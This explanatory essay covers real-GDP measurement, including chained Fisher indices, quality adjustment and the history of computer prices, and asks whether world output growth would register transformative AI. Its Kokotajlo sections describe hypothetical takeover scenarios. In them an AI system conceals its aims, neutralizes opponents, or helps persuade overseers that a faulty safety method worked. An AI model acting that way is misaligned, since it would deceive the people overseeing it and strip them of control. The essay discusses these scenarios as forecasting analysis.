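# Would real GDP register transformative AI? GDP compared with compute, energy and physical output

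## How real GDP is calculated

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value, at market prices, of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Nominal GDP uses the prices of that period. To get real GDP, statisticians remove price changes, so that what remains is meant to show changes in quantity. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDPs. AI forecasters often define transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by a large jump in the growth of real output. Whether measured growth would jump if such AI arrived depends on what statisticians count as production and how they add up thousands of different goods whose prices all change at once.

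### Why a loaf of bread counts once

A farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells a loaf to a household for $4. The three sales total $7, but statisticians count only the $4 loaf, the final good, because its price already includes the cost of the wheat and flour. The wheat and flour are intermediate goods, meaning that other producers use them up. Adding the value that each producer contributes ($1 from the farmer, $1 from the miller and $2 from the baker) also gives $4. In a Macmillan textbook's car example, sales of ore, steel and the finished vehicle total $34,700, but GDP is $21,500.

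If the baker starts paying 50 cents a loaf for an AI service that schedules the ovens and deliveries, and the loaf still sells for $4, GDP is still $4. The AI company contributes 50 cents, and the baker's contribution falls from $2 to $1.50. Real GDP rises only if the baker makes more or better bread, or if workers the bakery no longer needs make something else. So the AI that firms use affects GDP through the goods they sell, but the total doesn't show which part came from AI. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that statistical agencies do not yet collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys lump them together with other software. They compare AI with the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought from each other would have recorded more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system.

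Machines, buildings and software that a firm uses for more than a year are an exception, because they count as investment, which is part of final output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the US figures, has treated software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, according to its handbook chapter *Fundamental Concepts* (2019).

According to the same chapter, GDP excludes housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of relatives. It also excludes illegal trades, because data on them are lacking. GDP does include some things that nobody sells. BEA adds an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, so that GDP does not change when a family buys the house it was renting. It values the services of governments and charities at what they cost to provide. As a result, if automation lets a tax office do the same work with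 half the staff, the office adds less to nominal GDP than before.

### Spending and income

Every final good has a buyer, so one route to GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the first three items include goods from abroad. If the baker buys a foreign oven for $5,000, investment and imports both rise by $5,000, so GDP does not change.

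Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up income. The $4 paid for the loaf becomes wages, profit, rent or interest, apart from what goes to taxes on production and to replacing worn-out equipment. The two totals are equal in theory but differ slightly in practice because statisticians build them from different records. Neither total includes capital gains. When an AI company's share price doubles, its owners are richer, but GDP doesn't change because the price rise itself produces nothing.

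### Adding apples to oranges

Nominal GDP can double because a country makes twice as much or because everything costs twice as much. These are easy to tell apart when there is only one good, but with even two goods, the split between quantity and price depends on the method chosen, as BEA shows with the example of a small fruit market in the *Estimating Methods* chapter of its handbook (2023).

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
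|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

Spending rises from $5 to $9, or by 80 percent. How much of that is more fruit? One method values both years at the old prices. Write p for a price and q for a quantity, with 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later, and let Σ mean "add up over all goods":

Index at old prices = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

The fruit of year 2 would have cost 20 × $0.20 + 20 × $0.10 = $6 at the old prices. The fruit of year 1 did cost $5. The ratio is 1.20, so quantity rose by 20 percent. (Economists call this a Laspeyres index.) The alternative, a Paasche index, values both years at the new prices:

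Index at new prices = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

At year 2 prices, year 2's fruit cost $9, and year 1's fruit would have cost 10 × $0.25 + 30 × $0.20 = $8.50. The ratio is 1.059, so quantity rose by about 6 percent.

Both sums are correct. They differ because an apple was worth two oranges at the old prices and only one and a quarter at the new ones, and apples are the fruit whose quantity grew. People tend to buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so old prices usually give the higher figure. BEA splits the difference with the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two:

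Fisher index = √(index at old prices × index at new prices) = √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127

Real fruit output therefore grew by 12.7 percent. The corresponding Fisher price index is 1.597. Multiplying it by the quantity index of 1.127 gives 1.80, the factor by which total spending rose.

The gap between 6 and 20 percent in the fruit example is small compared with the gap that appears when a price collapses. Suppose an economy spends half its money on computing and half on everything else. The price of computing then falls by 99 percent and its quantity rises a hundredfold, while nothing else changes. Output grows about 50-fold at old prices but not quite twofold at new prices, and the Fisher index gives a tenfold rise. A forecast that "real output" will grow tenfold is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the index.

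For longer spans, statisticians use chaining. They compute a Fisher index between each pair of neighbouring years, using only those two years' prices, and multiply the results. In an example from Boston University's *Chapter 8 Appendix* (2020), output rises from 100 in the first year to 122.5 in the second. If the Fisher index between the second and third years is 1.152, the chained index for the third year is 122.5 × 1.152, or about 141. BEA has used the chained Fisher index as its main measure since 1996, and Statistics Canada has preferred it since 2001. With chaining, the real values of GDP's components no longer add up to real GDP, and *Chapter 8 Appendix* repeats a warning against comparing these "chained dollars" across years far from the reference year. Statisticians therefore have to calculate computers' share of the economy from spending at current prices.

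### Growth as a weighted sum

Spending at current prices also supplies the weights in the chained index, and this leads to the most useful formula in the subject. Nominal GDP is the sum of price times quantity over all goods. Over a very short period, it changes a little because quantities change and a little because prices do. Keep only the part that comes from quantities, divide by GDP, and the result is

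growth of real GDP = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Here g is the growth rate of a good's quantity and s is its share of total spending. Over such a short period, the old and new prices are almost the same, so the two indices give almost the same growth rate.

The formula works well even for the fruit, where the changes are large. Apples took 40 percent of spending in year 1 and 56 percent in year 2, so their average share is about 48 percent and that of oranges is about 52 percent. The quantity of apples doubled and that of oranges fell by a third. Weighting those changes by the average shares (in logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite) gives growth of 12.7 percent, the same as the Fisher index to one decimal place.

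Under this formula, AI's contribution to growth depends on its share of spending as well as how fast its output grows. If a good's output doubles in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth if the good accounts for 1 percent of all spending, but only about a tenth of a point if it accounts for 0.1 percent. How impressive the good is, or how much its users would miss it, affects the calculation only through what they pay for it.

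### Deflators, and a faster computer

The fruit example assumes that quantities are known, but statisticians usually know only how many dollars people spent on something, such as haircuts or software. They divide that spending by a price index, called the deflator, to get the quantity. In BEA's example, spending is $14 and the deflator is 112, with the reference year set to 100, so the real quantity is $14 / 1.12 = $12.50. If the price index is too high, the calculated quantity is too low, and vice versa.

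The hard part of calculating real GDP is accounting for changes in products. Suppose a shop sold 100 computers last year at $1,000 each. This year it sells 100 of a new model that is twice as fast, also at $1,000 each. Spending is $100,000 in both years. A statistician who compares only the price tags will find no change in price or real output, even though buyers got better computers for the same money.

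The traditional remedy is to compare the price of exactly the same model from one period to the next. This works for goods that seldom change but is less accurate where models and prices change quickly. For computers in its consumer price index, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies most of BEA's deflators, instead adopted a method that puts a money value on the improvement. If the faster processor is worth $200, based on prices from manufacturers or price-listing websites, the new machine would cost $800 without the improvement, against $1,000 a year ago. The statistician records a price fall of 20 percent and divides the $100,000 by 0.8 to get real output of $125,000. Real output therefore rises by 25 percent, although the shop sold the same number of machines for the same money.

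Another method, called hedonic, uses regression on the prices and features of many models to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. If twice the speed goes with a price 25 percent higher, the new model would have cost $1,250 last year. At $1,000 it is 20 percent cheaper, the same fall as before. All such corrections, which economists call quality adjustment, count an improvement in a product as a fall in its price, so the improvement appears as more quantity.

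The computer is twice as fast, but real output rises by only a quarter. This is because quality adjustment measures an improvement by what buyers pay for it, which need not match an engineer's measure of performance. Even with perfect price data, an AI model that scores ten times better on some test does not therefore count as ten times the output.

The price data are far from perfect. Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, describes how British telecommunications output had seemed to stagnate in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2021, Richard Heys and collaborators developed a new deflator in which quality-adjusted prices fell sharply, which meant the industry had grown much more than the old figures showed. Together with other changes of method, the correction reduced the estimated slowdown in national productivity growth by a quarter of a percentage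 point, a large revision to come mostly from statistical technique.

### What the statistic was for

National accounts date from the Great Depression, and adjusting them for price changes has been difficult from the start. In the early 1930s the US government had only scattered and sometimes conflicting data on how far the economy had fallen, according to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021). The Senate asked for estimates, and the economist Simon Kuznets produced them. The published summary, *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), shows that the income the nation produced, measured in dollars, fell by 53 percent in the three years after the 1929 peak. Prices had also fallen, but Kuznets had no price index that covered the whole economy. Using a wholesale price index as a stopgap gave a fall in volume of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

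Later additions to the accounts also served practical purposes. Officials planning the war economy wanted to know what the country could make and who was buying it, and in 1942 the government began publishing estimates of total expenditure. Regular inflation-adjusted figures followed in the early 1950s, when people worried about rising prices and wanted to track productivity and living standards. Practical uses still affect what the accounts include. One reason BEA gives for leaving out housework is that including it would make the accounts less useful for studying business cycles.

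Kuznets wrote in the best-known sentence of his 1934 Senate report, which appears in the book chapter *Measuring the economy*, that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income." In passages that Policy Research in Macroeconomics reprints in *GDP*, he complained that readers bring their own notions of productivity or welfare to the figures, regardless of what the estimator assumed. They conclude that a 30 percent fall in national income means a 30 percent fall in both the nation's productivity and its welfare, which is true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

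Technological capacity is even further from what Kuznets set out to measure. When a company does research for its own use, there is no sale price, so statisticians value the work by adding up its costs. A laboratory that spends $1 billion developing a model adds about $1 billion to investment, whether the model turns out to be useless or can do most office work.

### Four ways to miss a large change

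AI could change a great deal without a matching change in real GDP, and it could happen for quite different reasons.

Some AI use may never enter the national accounts. According to Coyle and Poquiz, in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. About 96 percent of users therefore paid nothing, and the accounts do not record the service they received as household consumption. GDP can even fall when a free service replaces a paid one. If a family plans its holiday with a free chatbot instead of paying a travel agent, the agent's fee drops out of GDP, though the family still takes the holiday. Statisticians could widen what they count to include free services, but they would have to guess what those services are worth.

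Real GDP can also understate growth when people do pay for AI services but the deflator is wrong, an error that a better price index would fix. AI services often get much better while the subscription price stays the same. This resembles the case of the faster computer, except that nobody sells the improvement separately. Suppose such services take 2 percent of all spending, spending on them is steady, and their true quality-adjusted price falls by 30 percent a year. Their real output then grows by 43 percent a year. If the deflator misses the price fall, their measured output doesn't grow, and measured real GDP growth is almost 0.9 percentage points a year too low.

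Shrinking weights follow from the definition of real GDP, not from a measurement error. Suppose the output of a good grows by 50 percent a year while its price halves each year, so that spending on it falls by a quarter each year. If the good starts with 2 percent of total spending and the rest of the economy stands still, it adds one percentage point to growth in the first year. Ten years later its output is still growing by 50 percent a year, but its share of spending is down to about 0.1 percent and it adds roughly 0.06 of a percentage point. A better deflator would not restore the weight, because the weight depends only on the dollars people spend. Anyone who finds this result absurd is objecting to the definition itself. One defence of the definition is that buyers have shown by their spending that a little more of the good is now worth very little to them.

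Finally, transformative AI may exist before it has any economic effect. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in December that could do the work of every accountant in the country. January's GDP would correctly show an ordinary month, because there is no extra output to count until firms have bought the system, rearranged their work around it and found something else for people to do. Even then, Coyle and Poquiz expect official statistics to register the transformation only after long lags, since agencies have to revise their industry classifications, their surveys and some of their concepts before they can record the new activity correctly.

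## World output growth as a milestone for transformative AI

People were extrapolating the growth of the whole human economy long before anyone connected this with AI. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus, extended it, and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were evidently joking, and world population growth has since fallen to half its 1968 peak. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), Michael Kremer carried the population series back a million years in 1993, and Robin Hanson became the first to use output over such long spans in 2000. Roodman also chose output, because he thinks it indicates a society's capacity to innovate better than population does.

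He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far off transformative AI was so that it could weigh AI risk against other causes. Gross world product was an obvious series to watch because it clearly shows the effect of the Industrial Revolution, the usual benchmark for transformative AI.

### The yardsticks in percent a year

Some forecasters state their milestones as growth rates and others as doubling times. If output doubles in T years, its average growth is

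growth per year = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Output doubles in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 19 years (the world economy, 2000 to 2019) | 3.7% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Roodman's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Open Philanthropy takes this to mean growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. According to *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Cotra added that the world economy would then more than double within four years. The two growth figures are consistent, since four years of growth at 20 percent multiply output by 2.07.

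The condition about profitable use makes the definition hypothetical. Software could meet the definition while measured growth stayed at 3 percent, because firms had not yet installed the software or because the law barred its use. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine until it is powerful enough to disrupt politics as well. Cotra's wording does not specify whether the definition counts uses that would be profitable but are illegal.

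Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses world output to define the speed of takeoff, forecasters' term for how abruptly AI would change the world. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This means growth must average 19 percent a year for four years before it reaches 100 percent in a single year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because AI good enough to produce 50 percent annual growth should arrive years before AI good enough to produce 100 percent. He chose output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

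*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff can count as slow even if growth rises sharply within a few years. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, total output grows by about 6, 11, 24 and 53 percent in the four years before that. Output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, although annual growth goes from 6 percent to 100 percent in five years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

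Roodman's yardstick is an extrapolation. Using estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he found that the bigger the world economy has been, the faster it has tended to double. A curve with that property reaches infinity at a finite date. The median date in his model, which includes random shocks, is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. His simplest fitted curve passes through $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before that date, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, one year before it. Those two points are enough to recover the formula:

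output = $500 trillion × (10 / years left until 2047)^1.79

growth rate = 1.79 / years left until 2047

The growth rate on this curve is about 6 percent in 2019, 18 percent in 2037 and 30 percent in 2041. Output doubles over the four years from mid-2034 to mid-2038, and the first one-year doubling begins around the end of 2043. The curve therefore reaches Cotra's threshold in about 2037. It also passes Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends several years before the one-year doubling begins.

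Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman treats the result as a sign that fast-growing systems are unstable and could collapse as easily as explode. His model also fits recent history poorly, since growth was faster in the 19th century than it predicts and has been slower since 1990. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* adds that over the past few decades, the model's date for infinite output would have kept getting later with each new year of data.

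### Odds on explosive growth

Forecasts based on these measures predict different things. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent, according to Open Philanthropy. Her forecast concerns what software could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so it could come true without measured growth ever reaching 20 percent. Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance that actual growth will reach 30 percent a year by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses the same 30 percent as the threshold for "explosive growth".

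Some of the model's simulated futures also give nearer dates. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the simulations to estimate about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030, but warns that this may be too hasty and that nobody should forecast AI this way. The warning seems right, because the model uses only past output and no information about AI. Christiano estimated the order of events rather than their dates. He put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30 percent.

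### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using economic growth to measure either the arrival of AI or the speed of takeoff. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could be the day an AI system seizes power, or years earlier if less advanced systems have already made a bad outcome hard to prevent.

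He first argues that if world growth jumps in the next two decades, AI will almost certainly be the cause, because the other candidates he considers, such as fusion power and space mining, are unlikely to have that effect so soon. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI acquires the capabilities that cause it to. He compares extrapolating GDP to predict AI with extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

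A loss of control would be an effect of AI capabilities too, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay:

date of faster growth = arrival of the capabilities that raise growth + time for them to take effect

date of lost control = arrival of the capabilities that remove control + time for them to take effect

The two dates need not coincide. Anyone who expects them to has to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo allows that control might be lost when growth picks up, or years afterwards. That is enough to support his claim that growth is a noisy guide, but he also thinks the loss of control will probably come first.

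One of his reasons is that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might still be worth using as a political faction's secret adviser. Another reason is that raising world growth may take years, because it means designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not even need conquest if its designers had used a faulty safety method. It might only have to help persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, which many respected humans would probably be arguing already.

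Growth could also stay low despite advanced AI if governments hoarded the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, for example, most of the best AI research might not be for sale.

### Two takeoffs that GDP would misclassify

Kokotajlo would rather judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period before control is lost. He considers takeoff slower the more that period has smaller failures to learn from, people who are worried, many competing projects with different kinds of system, and a world already changing in strange ways. He then describes two imaginary futures in which Christiano's test gives the opposite answer to his own.

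In one scenario, companies need several years to spread each new technology widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems make a lot of money, several projects compete, accidents give warning, and the public is alarmed. Then someone builds a system that conceals its aims and can neutralize its opponents much faster than companies can deploy their products. People lose control while growth is still normal. Soon afterwards, AI research speeds up so much that growth jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year without passing through 30. The takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test, even though humanity had years of warning.

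In the other future, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's large computing centers. They train bigger models for longer and produce a system of human-level intelligence that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralize its opponents quickly, but at that price it can replace hardly any workers. It is also short of computing power and subject to restrictions that take time to remove. World output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test, although the decisive events came with little warning.

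Both stories depend on assumptions chosen to separate growth from danger, so they show that the two need not occur together, but not how likely they are to occur separately. Kokotajlo expects some correlation between slow takeoff in his sense and slow takeoff in Christiano's, but probably not a very strong one.

### Conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then which part of the world would dominate the rest, and that other societies could do little to change it. Yet gross world product in 1700 still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up strongly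 only around 1850. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution but many times faster, a comparable shift of power could come before the growth.

An obvious objection to using world output is that growth speeds up first in a few leading countries, and the world total hides it. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so population is a reasonable stand-in for output. By one set of long-run estimates, Britain's population grew from 2 million to 3.9 million in the five centuries before 1500, and then to 8.6 million in the next two. Its growth rate roughly tripled, and even the world's rate doubled, from about 0.09 to 0.18 percent a year. An observer in Britain in 1700 would have had reason to think that something unusual was happening.

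This weakens the precedent considerably. It also suggests that anyone using growth as a warning signal for AI should watch GDP in the countries that use AI most, since a large boom in one of them could barely raise the world total. Kokotajlo's argument still holds in a weaker form, because most of the conquest came early in the acceleration, when growth was very low by later standards. Britain's growth rate also took centuries to triple, and a tripling within a few years would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary boom.

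### Would useful AI come before dangerous AI?

The main disagreement is about which capabilities arrive first. One argument is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can take control, so some useful capabilities should raise growth before the first dangerous one appears. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay with replies to objections, Kokotajlo answered that a few useful products would not be enough to raise world growth, because AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks people do. If that share is 30 percent, he thinks AI that could automate it might well be able to do something irreversible too.

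Kokotajlo reports in a later review of his own essay that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Firms could then use each generation of AI to raise output in the months or years before a much better one appeared. This argument concerns the delay in the first equation, so evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI could support or undermine it.

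The history of earlier technologies suggests that AI could take a long time to raise growth. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett cited a textbook in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring and may have reduced output and productivity at first. If AI follows the same pattern, growth could dip even as AI becomes more capable. Christiano's point about product cycles is a reason to think that AI might not follow it.

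World output growth is also a practical milestone because the figures are published, so two people who disagree about takeoff can bet on them. They might never agree on whether the world had become strange enough. Kokotajlo thinks measuring the right thing matters more than defining it precisely. Among published numbers, he thinks the market value of leading AI projects is significantly better than world output. Investors can respond to expected profits before any product is on sale.

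GDP is not a clear-cut measure, even for settling a bet. Statisticians revise it, sometimes by a lot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth in that quarter at 1.5 percent, and the figure is now 2.2 percent. Revisions of that size would not affect a bet on whether growth reaches 19 percent, but the choice of price index could, so the bettors would have to agree on an index in advance.

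### The evidence in 2026

AI capabilities were advancing quickly by several measures in 2026. In November, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that publicly available models were rapidly getting better at abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

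Another METR team examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range for the doubling as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

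The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories were included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check the whole case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative.

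US growth over the same period was unremarkable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent during the quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives rates of 2.1 and 2.2 percent for the two quarters before that, and only 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters, output grew by about 2.2 percent, below the average of 3.1 percent since 1947 reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

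Even the best of those quarters is far below every benchmark. Cotra's threshold is at least 20 percent a year, and doubling in four years requires 19 percent. Kokotajlo suggested he would call world growth noticeably faster at 9 percent or more, and Roodman's curve puts it at about 8.5 percent in 2026. The strong third quarter also does not show that AI was doing much of the economy's work. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to investment in software and the AI buildout, which counts toward GDP even if the AI proves useless. Econbrowser notes that much of the AI spending went to imported equipment, so its net contribution to GDP was smaller.

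These figures count against an argument Kokotajlo criticized. People had told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should also give nearly a 50 percent chance to world growth of 8 percent by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. World growth was far below that in 2025. If the argument were sound, transformative AI should now look much further off than it did in 2020. Yet METR's assessment points to faster progress, and Cotra, who now works there, said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. The lack of a growth boom is therefore weak evidence about how far AI has advanced.

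The dispute between Christiano and Kokotajlo remains open because it concerns whether growth rises before people lose control, and neither the rise nor the loss of control has clearly happened. Slow growth so far is compatible with Christiano's view. In the example where AI output triples every year, four years before the first one-year doubling begins, the economy has grown by only about 4 percent over the previous year. A quarter like the third quarter of 2026 could be the start of a slow takeoff or an ordinary investment boom, and the growth rate alone is not enough to tell which.

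## Computers: how chained GDP treats a collapse in price

Until 1996, BEA measured real GDP at the prices of a fixed base year, which it moved forward about every five years. As computers became much cheaper every year and sold in much larger quantities, the measured growth rate of the whole economy came to depend on which year's prices BEA used.

An article in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1995) illustrates the problem by comparing the prices of a mainframe and a new house. In 1977 a small mainframe might have cost $800,000, more than 18 times the price of a house. By 1987 a system with the same capacity cost $80,000, somewhat less than a house, and by 1995 it could cost as little as $30,000, less than a quarter of the price of a house. The national accounts in 1995 still used 1987 as the base year, so they valued such a computer at roughly the same amount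 as a house, about four times its relative price in 1995.

In *Chain-weighting* (1995), Steindel imagines a factory that makes widgets, which take the same materials and labor as computers and sell for the same price in 1995. If the factory switches to making computers, its output is worth no more than before, but real GDP at 1987 prices rises because computers cost more than widgets in 1987.

### Growth of 4.5 percent or 37 percent

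Between 1982 and 1987, computer prices fell by 17 percent a year and computer output rose by 34 percent a year. When BEA moved its base year from 1982 to 1987, its estimate of annual real GDP growth for 1977 to 1990 dropped by 0.2 percentage points, and computers were a large part of the reason. The first estimate for the second quarter of 1995 showed real GDP rising at an annual rate of 0.5 percent at 1987 prices but falling at a rate of 0.2 percent on the chained measure.

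The problem would soon have become much worse. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 using the prices of four different years:

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

All four figures describe the same goods in the same year. At 1970 prices, growth in 1998 easily exceeds Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30 percent for transformative AI. A forecaster who values future output at today's prices is doing the same kind of calculation, and should expect much higher growth than the official statistics will show.

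Using late prices causes the opposite error in early years, because they give little weight to goods that were expensive at the time and have since become cheap. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis extended its chained figures back to 1929, it raised average growth for 1929 to 1958 from 2.8 to 3.4 percent a year.

Steindel reports that some observers disliked the change because they believed high technology was causing a growth spurt, which the new method would hide by lowering measured growth in recent years. He answered that there was little quantitative evidence of such a spurt, and that moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered the figures. The critics also complained that BEA was correcting the weights while overstated inflation was still hiding growth within individual industries. Later research on computer chips supports this second complaint.

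### The same ten years measured three ways

To see what chaining does, suppose people spend $100 a year, $10 of it on computers. Each year the quantity of computers they buy doubles and the price halves, so spending on computers stays at $10. The quantity of everything else grows by 1 percent a year, and spending on it stays at $90. After ten years, people buy 1,024 times as many computers and about 10.5 percent more of everything else.

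At the starting prices, output after ten years is worth $10 × 1,024 + $90 × 1.105, or about $10,339, so it has risen 103-fold. At the final prices, the original output is worth $81.49 (one cent of computers and $81.48 of other goods) and output after ten years is worth $100, so it has risen 1.2-fold.

To chain the figures, a statistician calculates a Fisher index for each year and multiplies the ten results:

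index at the earlier year's prices = 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1.01 = 1.109

index at the later year's prices = 1 / (0.10 / 2 + 0.90 / 1.01) = 1.063

Fisher index = √(1.109 × 1.063) = 1.086

ten-year rise = 1.0856¹⁰ = 2.27

| Method | Growth in the first year | Growth in the tenth year | Ten-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 10.9% | 98% | 103-fold |
| Final prices | 1.0% | 6.3% | 1.2-fold |
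| Chained | 8.6% | 8.6% | 2.3-fold |

The quantities change by the same percentages every year, but only the chained growth rate is constant. When output is valued at starting prices, computers make up more and more of the total, and growth seems to accelerate sharply. The early improvements hardly count at final prices, so growth seems to pick up only near the end.

Chained growth is steady here because computers stay at 10 percent of spending. Suppose that for some years their price falls faster than their quantity rises, until their share drops to 1 percent. If quantity then goes back to doubling each year while the price halves, chained growth is 1.7 percent instead of 8.6 percent. Computer output is growing as fast as before, but it adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth.

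### Why the parts no longer add up

In the ten-year example, the chained components do not add up to the chained total. With the starting year as the reference year, the chained total after ten years is $227, but computers alone come to $10,240 in the same units. Subtracting computers from the total to measure the rest of the economy would give about minus $10,000.

The total is so much smaller because each computer adds less to it as computers get cheaper, while the computer series values every machine at its starting price. A "chained dollar" of computers is therefore a different unit from a chained dollar of GDP.

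The mistake is harder to spot in real data. US real GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1996 to 1998. Whelan shows that subtracting computer output, measured in 1992 dollars, seems to leave growth of only 2.1 percent for everything else, as if computers had produced almost half of all growth. The calculation subtracts too much because it values computers at their high 1992 prices. Dividing real high-tech investment by real equipment investment also misleadingly suggests that high-tech goods made up more than half of equipment investment.

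Whelan recommends using shares of current spending instead:

growth of everything else = (total growth − computers' share × computers' growth) / (1 − computers' share)

If GDP grows by 4 percent, and computers make up 1 percent of spending and their output grows by 40 percent, the rest of the economy grows by about 3.6 percent. Separating AI from the rest of GDP also requires weighting its growth by its share of spending.

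### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that real GDP hides technological revolutions. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he notes that US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guesses that a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. At those prices, output would have grown by a factor of hundreds.

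Wentworth explains the gap with an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1 a unit. The price of brass then falls to 10 cents and its output rises to 15 units, while apples stay the same. Total output triples at the old prices but grows by only 36 percent at the new ones. The more the price of brass falls, the less its growth counts at the new prices. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing.

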